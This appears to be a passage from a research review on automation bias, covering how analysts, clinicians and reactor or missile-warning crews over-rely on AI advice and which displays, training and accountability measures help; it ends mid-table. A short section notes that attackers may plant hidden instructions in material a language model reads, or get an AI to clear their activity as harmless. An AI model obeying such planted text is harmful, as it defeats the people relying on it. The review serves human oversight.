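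Pekaric and colleagues also conclude that language models can increase automation bias, particularly in less resilient people. The evidence is weak. They did not plant wrong advice, and the students chose when to use a model, so it is unclear whether a model caused any given wrong answer. In the aided group, resilience scores correlated strongly with accuracy, but there were only ten students and their scores were very close together.

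In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) describe a simulation in which people's first experiences with an AI seemed to fix their attitude to it. Some came to accept its recommendations almost automatically after early successes, and others kept overriding it after an early mistake, even once it had become reliable. This fits the first-failure effect. However, they also state that every participant saw the same alerts and system behaviour in the same order, so it is unclear how the researchers compared people who had met an early error with people who had not.

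### What analysts want, and what they do

The usual safeguard is for an AI to recommend and a person to decide, but many analysts dislike working that way. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. They preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and had little desire for anything in between. Analysts who see reviewing an AI's work as a chore may not do it well, though preferences don't show how well people perform.

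The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) were more favourable to human review. Most wanted a person to verify language models' output before it took effect, and they rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above fabricated answers. A few admitted they did not always check. One manager expected colleagues to skip a review because the tool had been working well, "and then they skip it again and again".

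Security staff used to complain mostly about false alarms, but these practitioners' main worry was that a trusted model would miss an attack. Most wanted models to err on the side of raising alarms. Market competition may discourage this, since *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, lists a low false-positive rate as something automated tools compete on.

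Records of everyday use show more limited delegation. In the *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 just over 3,000 questions in ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They used it mostly for routine tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text.

Newer tools do much more of the investigation. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university SOC and built an AI that runs the lookups and drafts a report, while an analyst still closes the ticket. The AI can read the SOC's systems but not change them. When analysts used it, they reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work takes manually.

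The researchers attribute the high rate of reuse to reports that were easy to verify, with screenshots and evidence laid out as an analyst would present them. That is plausible, but they did not plant any errors in the reports, so the reuse rate does not show that analysts were checking them. They also found that analysts trusted the AI more as they adapted its instructions to their own habits. A report in the analyst's preferred format is easier to check, but it could also seem more reliable than it is.

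### Attackers and time pressure

Intruders can adapt to the people looking for them, whereas faults in a reactor or a warning system usually don't. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts adopt shortcuts, such as suppressing whole categories of alert or trusting a tool's severity score, and that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. If an attacker gets an AI to classify their activity as harmless, the alert drops down the queue or disappears, and anyone who does look at it is less suspicious.

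The Microsoft figures give an idea of the size of this benefit. If the AI misses 20% of malicious emails and unaided analysts would miss 17% of those, 3.4% of all malicious emails get past both. When analysts can see the AI's verdict, they miss 46% of the emails the AI missed, so 9.2% get past both, nearly three times as many. With automatic closing, all 20% get past this stage.

Attackers can also try more than once. If the AI has an independent 20% chance of clearing each of ten different malicious emails, there is an 89% chance that it clears at least one. The emails it catches may alert the SOC to the others, but only if someone connects them. A miss rate measured on past emails could underestimate how often the AI would miss emails from an attacker who learns what it tends to ignore.

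A language model creates a further risk because it reads material that the attacker wrote. Several practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study worried, without being prompted, that hidden instructions in such material could change what a model does. If an attacker could influence both the verdict and its explanation, an analyst who read only the explanation would have no independent evidence.

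The control group in the Microsoft trial took about 57 minutes to work through 25 emails, so the last email waited nearly an hour. With the AI's ranking, analysts could finish the five flagged emails in about 13 minutes. If AI helps attackers go from first access to serious damage in half an hour, ranking the queue may be the only way for a person to reach the alert in time. But if the AI wrongly clears an attack, the ranking puts it behind all the flagged emails.

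Some practitioners would let software act first. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. But a manager pointed out that wrongly isolating a critical server disrupts the business.

Both can be right, because the costs differ. Suppose waiting for an analyst during a real attack costs $2,000. If wrongly locking an account costs $50, locking it immediately is worthwhile whenever the alert is more than about 2.4% likely to be real. If wrongly isolating a server costs $20,000, the alert has to be more than about 91% likely to be real. Faster attacks make waiting more expensive. If the cost of waiting rises to $20,000, the threshold for isolating the server falls to 50%, and a SOC would be justified in acting without a person's approval on much weaker evidence. Automatic action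 doesn't help when the AI has wrongly classified an attack as harmless, and faster attacks leave an analyst less time to notice the mistake.

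## Changes to displays and workflow

Designers can change what a person sees, when they see it, and what they must do before accepting a machine's advice. Most of these changes are meant to make people check more often or make each check more likely to find an error. Nearly all the experiments used clinicians, students or members of the public, so they are better evidence of which changes are promising than of how much those changes would help a warning officer, a reactor crew or a security analyst.

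### Recording a judgement first

In a judgement-first sequence, the software hides its verdict until the person has entered their own. This is meant to reduce commission errors caused by anchoring, because the person examines the evidence before seeing the software's verdict. It does not help people catch attacks that the software never flags.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. In another, by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors reading heart traces and MRI scans were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, but wrong advice also swayed them more. When they answered first, some clung to their own answers, and others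 trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

The order may matter less for average accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI that also summarised where it and the clinician disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. These averages don't show how often the clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis, the error the order is supposed to prevent.

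The main drawback of recording a judgement before seeing the AI's is the time it takes. If a security analyst spends 20 seconds doing this for each of 300 alerts, that takes 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Doing it for a random tenth of the alerts would take ten minutes, and managers could still estimate how often the AI changes analysts' minds. The other drawback is that analysts may stick to their first answer when the AI is right. The dermatologists described earlier answered first and then rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. However, the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's advice first, so answering first may not be the cause.

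### Required checks and delays

A cognitive forcing function requires people to do something before they can accept advice, such as wait, ask to see the advice or answer a question about it. It is meant to reduce commission errors caused by accepting advice too quickly.

In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to request it, and some had to give their own answer before seeing it. These people relied on the AI less when it was wrong than people who were simply shown its advice with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. The groups performed similarly when the AI was right, so the extra steps did not make people reject good advice.

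The wording of a question also affects over-reliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, but participants thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. Buçinca's participants also preferred the displays that reduced over-reliance least, so user preference is a poor guide to choosing a forcing function.

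Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca's experiment, people who enjoy such thinking also benefited more from forcing. This is a serious limitation, because the people most inclined to accept advice without thinking may also click through the prompt.

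Frequent prompts also slow analysts down. A ten-second delay on each of 300 alerts adds up to 50 minutes, and an analyst who sees the same question 300 times a day will probably stop reading it. Prompts would make more sense if they appeared only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as isolating a critical server.

### Showing confidence or withholding advice

A confidence display shows the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right, for example as a percentage. It is meant to reduce commission errors on the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. In the earlier example of security software with 10 difficult alerts in every 100, marking those alerts made checking worthwhile. But the display helps only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong and people respond to the confidence shown.

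People often don't respond enough to signs that an AI could be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes showing people the AI's two most likely answers, which signals that the top one could be wrong. Among 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, people became much more accurate on the 46 that the AI had got right, but improved by only 5.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7) on the 76 it had got wrong.

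A stronger version withholds doubtful advice altogether. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians treating patients with breathing failure. On the decisions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Showing another group a message that the model was deferring to them restored part of the lost accuracy.

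However, the message also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated, especially if they had not used AI in their own practice. They seem to have taken the lack of an answer from the AI as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. In missile warning, officers might likewise read "no assessment" as "no attack", which would replace a commission error with an omission error.

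A real system would probably do worse, because it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation gives the AI's reasons along with its verdict, either in text or as a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the verdict. Explanations are meant to help people notice bad reasons and reject the advice based on them.

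The 13-state trial of clinicians mentioned earlier was a hard test of this idea. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained some models to be biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps exposed this kind of bias by highlighting irrelevant features of the chest X-ray, such as low bone density.

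The 457 clinicians had a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Biased AI lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with heatmap explanations. The 95% confidence interval for that 2.2-point benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have prevented almost two-thirds of the harm or made it about a quarter worse. Nobody should depend on heatmaps to expose a biased model, although the trial does not prove that they are useless.

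Romeo and Conti similarly conclude from their review that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system but often don't make their decisions more accurate. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation significantly improved people's ability to spot wrong advice.

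Some newer results are more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations, although 20 got worse. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that heatmaps helped experts with visual inspection in two experiments. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports that AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and that adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

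The largest gain comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the AI showed | Accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
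|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only a few cases. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect in another, which was limited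 to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A control-room crew can't check an explanation like "the pattern is consistent with a valve fault," however reasonable it sounds. They could compare "the water level in steam generator B has risen 4% in ten minutes" with a gauge, although even a good explanation like this takes time to read.

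### Two meanings of transparency

"Transparent" automation can mean either that operators see how it works or that they don't notice it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. Electronic stability control in cars is a successful example of seeing-through transparency. It corrects a skid without the driver having to understand or approve anything.

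Boeing took the same approach with the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down without alerting the pilots, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew's manual. When a faulty sensor triggered the software in the two crashes mentioned earlier, the pilots fought a system they had no means of understanding. Showing them more of the automation's workings would have helped, but extra information can overload people. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment at Halden in which it distracted operators from their main tasks.

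Invisible automation is therefore suitable only if it is very unlikely to need human help. An AI that filters missile-warning data does not meet that standard, because officers may have to judge whether the filter has removed something important.

The best-known design for seeing-into transparency is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which US military researchers developed for people supervising autonomous agents. A display shows what the agent is doing, then adds its reasons, and then adds what it expects to happen. The aim is to help people notice when an agent is going wrong. Skraaning and colleagues found mixed results in experiments published up to 2020:

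| Outcome | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes did not |
| Trust | Convincing changes in some experiments, but only in parts of the data in others |
| Workload | Mostly weak or not significant |
| Situation awareness | Small effects in one experiment and none in another; several others did not report it |

Different experiments also put different information at the same level of the model, so it is hard to tell which information made the difference. An increase in trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the agent too little. In a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with a transparent AI adviser. According to Romeo and Conti, feedback meant to calibrate the students' trust did not help them recognise wrong advice.

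### Links to the raw evidence

A display can link each of the AI's claims to the log entry, sensor reading or page of a safety document it is based on. This makes the claims easier to check and is meant to reduce commission errors that happen because people don't look for contrary evidence.

No published experiment appears to have tested such links by themselves. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues in which people checked less when a dashboard showed a single combined score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. More thorough checking was associated with better decisions, but the single score did not significantly reduce decision quality. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that showed the intermediate steps behind an AI's advice. The workflow could help when tasks were difficult and the advice was misleading,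 but people who made mistakes at those steps sometimes then rejected good advice.

Links can also make the evidence look complete when it isn't. If the AI chooses which three readings to show, it may leave out the one that contradicts its conclusion. The display should also link to the full feed, and someone needs time to open it. Even then, easy access to the evidence is not always enough, as the experiment with nurses showed.

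### A second source that does not share the AI's data

Displays can also show a reading that has not passed through the AI, as the direct satellite feeds did for SAC's officers in 1980. This can expose both commission and omission errors. In nuclear warning, the best evidence for this approach still comes from the 1980 incidents rather than from an experiment.

How much a second source helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two systems each wrongly report an attack 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors because they share data, both will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often.

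An AI can also lose its independence by seeing a person's answer. In the clinicians' trial, the AI had instructions to reason independently even when it went second. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but 3% of the time when it went first. A judgement-first system should therefore record the person's answer without passing it to the AI.

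A second source costs money to build and staff, and requiring both sources to agree would cause more missed attacks. If each source independently detects 95% of real attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time, so the share missed rises from 5% to about 10%. In missile warning, treating disagreement as a reason to investigate is safer than letting either source veto the other.

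### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does during the work. It might take over routine tasks when an operator is overloaded and hand some back when the workload is light, so that the operator stays involved. It is meant to reduce complacency and the omission errors that follow from it.

In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. More limited research suggested that it also helped operators notice automation failures and recover from them. But it also makes the system more complicated. Operators have to know at each moment which tasks are theirs and which are automated, and a badly timed handover can interrupt them when they are busiest. O'Hara and Higgins found little detailed guidance on designing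 such systems.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe a related system for digital nuclear control rooms, which limits what an AI may do when it predicts that the operator is likely to make an error. It works in four steps:

1. Software diagnoses the event and matches each step of the written procedure to the buttons and screens the operator will need.
2. A simulation of the operator's thinking predicts how long the steps will take and where the operator may become overloaded or confused.
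3. A language model estimates the chance of human error under the current conditions.
4. A "safety gate" combines these predictions. If the risk is low, the AI may help with minor tasks such as finding a screen. If it is high, the AI may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with graduate students following shutdown procedures on a full-scope reactor simulator. They report that its predicted task times closely matched records of the students' cursor movements and that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. This is modest evidence that the software can predict how long novices will take and how hard they will find the work. The sample size is unclear because the paper describes three students who each spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task, at most two hours in total, but reports about three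 hours of data and later mentions six participants.

The validation did not test whether the gate prevents errors. It included no comparison with the gate turned off and no deliberately wrong advice, and the participants were students rather than licensed crews. The students also marked off each step on a paper card, which Xiao and colleagues say effectively eliminated omissions, so the test could not show whether the software would have prevented any.

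A more basic problem with the design is that the gate predicts the operator's mistakes, not the AI's, so an operator who is coping well could still receive bad advice. When the gate predicts that the operator is overloaded, it requires the operator's approval for more of the AI's suggestions. This prevents the AI from acting alone, but it relies on the operator's judgement when the gate predicts it will be worst.

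### A disputed missile warning

Suppose an AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data reports an 85% chance that a submarine has launched missiles. A satellite feed that bypasses the AI shows no launch, and the warning officer has four minutes to tell commanders whether the warning is credible. In this invented example, the officer could use the time like this:

| Time | What the officer does |
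|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Looks at the direct sensor readings and records "attack", "no attack" or "unclear" |
| 0:20–0:40 | Sees the AI's verdict, its confidence and a list of the sensors it used |
| 0:40–1:40 | Opens the raw feeds that support or contradict the verdict |
| 1:40–3:00 | Calls the staff of a sensor that the AI did not use |
| 3:00–4:00 | Reports the AI's verdict, the sensor readings and the officer's own judgement separately |

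The list of sensors is important because it tells the officer how much the blank satellite feed is worth. Suppose the satellite detects 99% of real launches and correctly shows nothing 99% of the time when there is no launch. If the AI did not use that satellite, and its errors are unrelated to the satellite's, the blank feed lowers the chance of an attack from 85% to about 5%:

(0.85 × 0.01) ÷ (0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

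If the AI has already accounted for the blank feed, the officer should not count it again, and the estimate stays at 85%. If it has not, but the supposed launch is so recent that the satellite would have had only a 50% chance of detecting it, the blank feed lowers the estimate only to about 74%. The display should therefore distinguish "nothing detected" from "too early to detect".

Four minutes leaves little time to read a long explanation. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts seldom asked an AI for explanations, mainly because of time pressure. When they did, it was usually because the AI had disagreed with their initial decision. A one- or two-sentence explanation that the officer can open when the AI disagrees with them would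 be more practical.

A compulsory delay would use up time the officer needs for the phone call, though a single question about the AI's main assumption might take only ten seconds. Estimating the officer's risk of error the way NuHF-Claw does is too slow, because the language-model step alone can take up to 150 seconds, more than half the time available. Changing the AI's tasks partway through the warning would give the officer one more thing to keep track of.

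The short first look at the sensors is worth protecting even though time is tight. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem first. The experiment had only 40 participants, who estimated quantities and solved spatial puzzles, so nobody knows whether 20 seconds would be enough for a warning officer. Crews could find out by running the same disputed warning in a simulator with different time limits.

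## Training, accountability and staffing

Operators learn to check a machine mostly by seeing it fail, and much less from being warned that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two methods on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the students could check it by calling up tank levels and flow rates. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training.

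In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis:

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The experiment produced usable data from only 23 participants, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed fault, the warned group had also seen a failure, and the difference had almost disappeared.

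The training did not reduce commission errors. By the end of the test, every student had worked with an aid that missed faults, and about three-quarters still accepted its wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. The first-failure effect may therefore be limited to the kind of failure experienced, so trainers need to stage both a missed problem and a wrong diagnosis.

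### How long the benefit lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a similar task in which the aid's final diagnosis was wrong. Half had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of those 44, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen an earlier failure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 to 29 percentage points, so seeing an early failure probably helps, but the benefit could be small.

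Trust and checking recovered at different speeds. In the longer sessions, of about two hours, students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still kept checking, and looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure.

In another experiment, 45 people took the test a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to error when the aid misdiagnosed one, so the gap in their training remained. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. Neither result shows how often a working analyst or reactor operator would need a refresher over a career.

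There is less evidence on whether seeing failures makes people distrust good advice. Students who had seen the early failure did not spend significantly longer on checks, which is encouraging, but Manzey and colleagues did not measure how often they rejected correct diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues found that people were wary only of the function that had failed, although they cite an older study in which distrust spread from one function to others. Trainers can guard against unwarranted distrust by mixing staged failures with plenty of good advice and scoring how people respond to both.

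Training also has to cover how people use evidence after they open it. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Asking trainees what a reading showed and whether it fits the diagnosis would test their use of the evidence better than recording that they opened it.

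### What instructions can do

Skitka tested three briefings on students who flew the simulated aircraft described earlier. One told the students they could verify the aid's instructions, and another told them they must. The third also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Briefing | Average commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
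| You must verify, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the third briefing significantly reduced commission errors, and none affected omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not help. The explanation is worth giving but not enough, because even the best-briefed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

This partly conflicts with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey, whose experiments found a benefit from seeing failures, co-wrote the review. The two positions are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate", since no method described here came close to eliminating the bias.

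Professional experience is a poor substitute for this kind of training. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

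### Having to justify a decision

Accountability, in this research, means expecting to explain your decisions to someone. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation to do something. For example, an analyst can be responsible for a queue of alerts without expecting anyone to ask why they closed one.

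Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation. In one, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. In a simulated combat experiment reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

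Results for professionals are less clear. In their cockpit study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but whether pilots said they felt accountable did matter. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) likewise report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more and made fewer errors.

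One explanation is that professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's request adds little. Another is that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Either way, an employer can't assume that requiring a signature will produce the benefit. Stein similarly distinguishes a personal sense of accountability from mere compliance with procedure, which did not give the same protection.

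The design of the review probably matters too. Wilkins cites research on human decisions in general, which found that accountability helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know their audience. People who know what their boss thinks can simply agree. A SOC could tell analysts at the start of each month that a senior colleague, chosen at random, will ask them to explain a few decisions. The sample should include decisions to accept the AI's verdict, because asking only about overrides would teach analysts not to override. Nobody knows how long the effect of such a review would last.

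### When a second person is a real check

In Skitka's study, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. A parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

There are reasons to expect either result. People can work harder when others are present, but they can also put in less effort as part of a group, which is called social loafing. In one experiment Skitka cites, people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

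A second analyst is most useful when they look at different evidence from the first. Suppose one analyst misses 20% of the attacks that an AI has wrongly cleared. If a second analyst independently misses 20% too, only 4% get past both. But if both read the same AI summary, the second might miss 60% of the attacks that the first missed, and 12% would get through. The second analyst should therefore work from the logs and reach a conclusion before hearing the first analyst's.

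Finally, someone has to act on what the second analyst finds. Suppose the first analyst misses 20% of attacks and the second independently catches 80% of those misses. If a supervisor ignores half of the second analyst's objections, 12% of attacks still get through instead of 4%. Aviation has struggled with this problem for decades. In most serious airline incidents between 2000 and 2020, the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring, so the person whose job was to spot mistakes had to correct a superior. A useful rule is that either analyst can pause an irreversible action, and only someone who has looked at the disputed evidence can overrule that analyst.

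Independent checks roughly double the work. Few security operations centers (SOCs) could staff them for every alert, but isolating a critical server or reporting a missile attack as credible would justify the extra work.

### Practice without the AI

People also need to be able to do the work when the machine is wrong or unavailable. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues measured how well 56 students managed faults by hand before and after several sessions with an aid. The aid only diagnosed faults for one group, also recommended repairs for a second, and carried out the repairs as well for a third.

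Students whose aid carried out the repairs did not get better at controlling the system by hand, while the other groups did. All the groups improved at diagnosing faults, even though every aid did that for them, probably because they kept checking the diagnoses and so got practice. Similarly, analysts may keep their skill at reading logs if they read them before accepting a verdict, and lose it if they only approve summaries.

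Manzey and colleagues caution that laboratory studies lasting a few hours may understate skill losses that develop over months or years. Stein recommends periodic manual exercises for nuclear safety reviewers, a sensible precaution even without a measured rate of skill loss. Reviewers could assess one section of an application from the original documents before seeing the AI's findings. Reactor crews could run a simulated fault with the aid switched off, and warning officers could assess a recorded event from the sensor feeds alone.

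Manual practice is unlikely to fix complacency, however, since the 2010 review found that simple practice does not overcome it, even in experts. An operator who is excellent at diagnosing faults by hand may still not look for one when the screen shows no alarms.

### Planted alerts in live work

Planted alerts let people keep experiencing a machine's failures after training ends. Organisations can plant them during normal work and record each person's hit rate, as airports do with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images.

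Those hit rates measure how well screeners find inserted images. Real weapons turn up too rarely to test directly whether the insertions make screeners better at finding them. A screener's hit rate is also imprecise when it is based on few insertions. If a screener finds 80% of the images, it takes about 60 insertions to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

A SOC should plant some of its test attacks beside harmless events that the AI has flagged. In one experiment, screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector had marked another part of the same bag. Tests that used only isolated attacks would miss this problem.

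### How organisations discourage checking

Training has little chance of working if employers penalize people for using it, most obviously through speed targets. If an analyst has 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift and spends five minutes on each proper check and 30 seconds on each remaining alert, the analyst can properly check 73 alerts, or about a quarter. That leaves no time for breaks or for dealing with an actual intrusion. A manager who wants half of the alerts properly checked needs more staff or fewer alerts, because telling analysts to be vigilant doesn't give them more time.

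A tool introduced to save time can make this worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher's summary of their own work in Tech Policy Press, reports that systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to spot even obvious errors. The summary gives too little detail to judge the size of the effect, but it suggests that early gains in speed are a poor reason to raise quotas.

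Penalties for overriding the AI can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a wrong override is ten times as bad for an analyst's career as following wrong advice, because "the tool said so" is an accepted excuse. An analyst who cares only about their career would override the AI only if it were more than 91% likely to be wrong. But if a missed intrusion costs the organisation $2,000 and a false alarm costs $20, the organisation would want the analyst to override a "harmless" verdict that was more than 1% likely to be wrong. When the chance of error is between 1% and 91%, an analyst who defers to the AI is responding sensibly to bad incentives, and training about automation bias won't change that response.

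Procedures can also require people to defer to automated systems. The Army's guidance for Patriot crews did this by making automatic engagement the default. Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian example at the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Officials accepted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, even though accepting them meant believing that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud. A researcher studying the case blamed "the gross failure of management" rather than the technology. The branch managers had noticed that something was wrong, so more vigilance from them would not have helped.

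Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations review their policies whenever a system's capabilities change. The review should cover how many recommendations each person handles, what happens to people who override the system, and whether anyone has the authority to switch it off.

### A monthly programme for a SOC

*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) proposes that SOCs assess how well their automation performs and train analysts in how it works. The programme below is one way to do both. It assumes 20 analysts who each work 160 hours a month and handle 6,000 alerts, and all its results are invented.

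| When | What each analyst does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Works through an exercise in which the AI misses one attack and misdiagnoses another | 1 hour |
| Throughout the month | Handles ten planted alerts mixed in with the real ones | 50 minutes |
| Once, on a random day | Works half a shift without the AI | 4 hours |
| Last week | Explains three randomly chosen decisions and discusses the team's results | 1 hour |

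This takes about 4% of the analyst's time, and the half-shift without the AI still gets real work done.

**Planted alerts.** Eight of the ten planted alerts are attacks. The AI correctly flags four of them and wrongly clears the other four, and the software hides the AI's verdict on two alerts in each group. The remaining two alerts are harmless but wrongly flagged by the AI, so that analysts can't score well by reporting everything. Analysts know that some alerts are planted but not when they will appear.

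If only 0.01% of ordinary alerts are real attacks, an analyst would see about 13 planted attacks for every real one. Analysts should therefore treat every attack as real until the software identifies it as planted.

**Scoring.** The team's results for 160 planted attacks might look like this:

| | AI's verdict shown | AI's verdict hidden |
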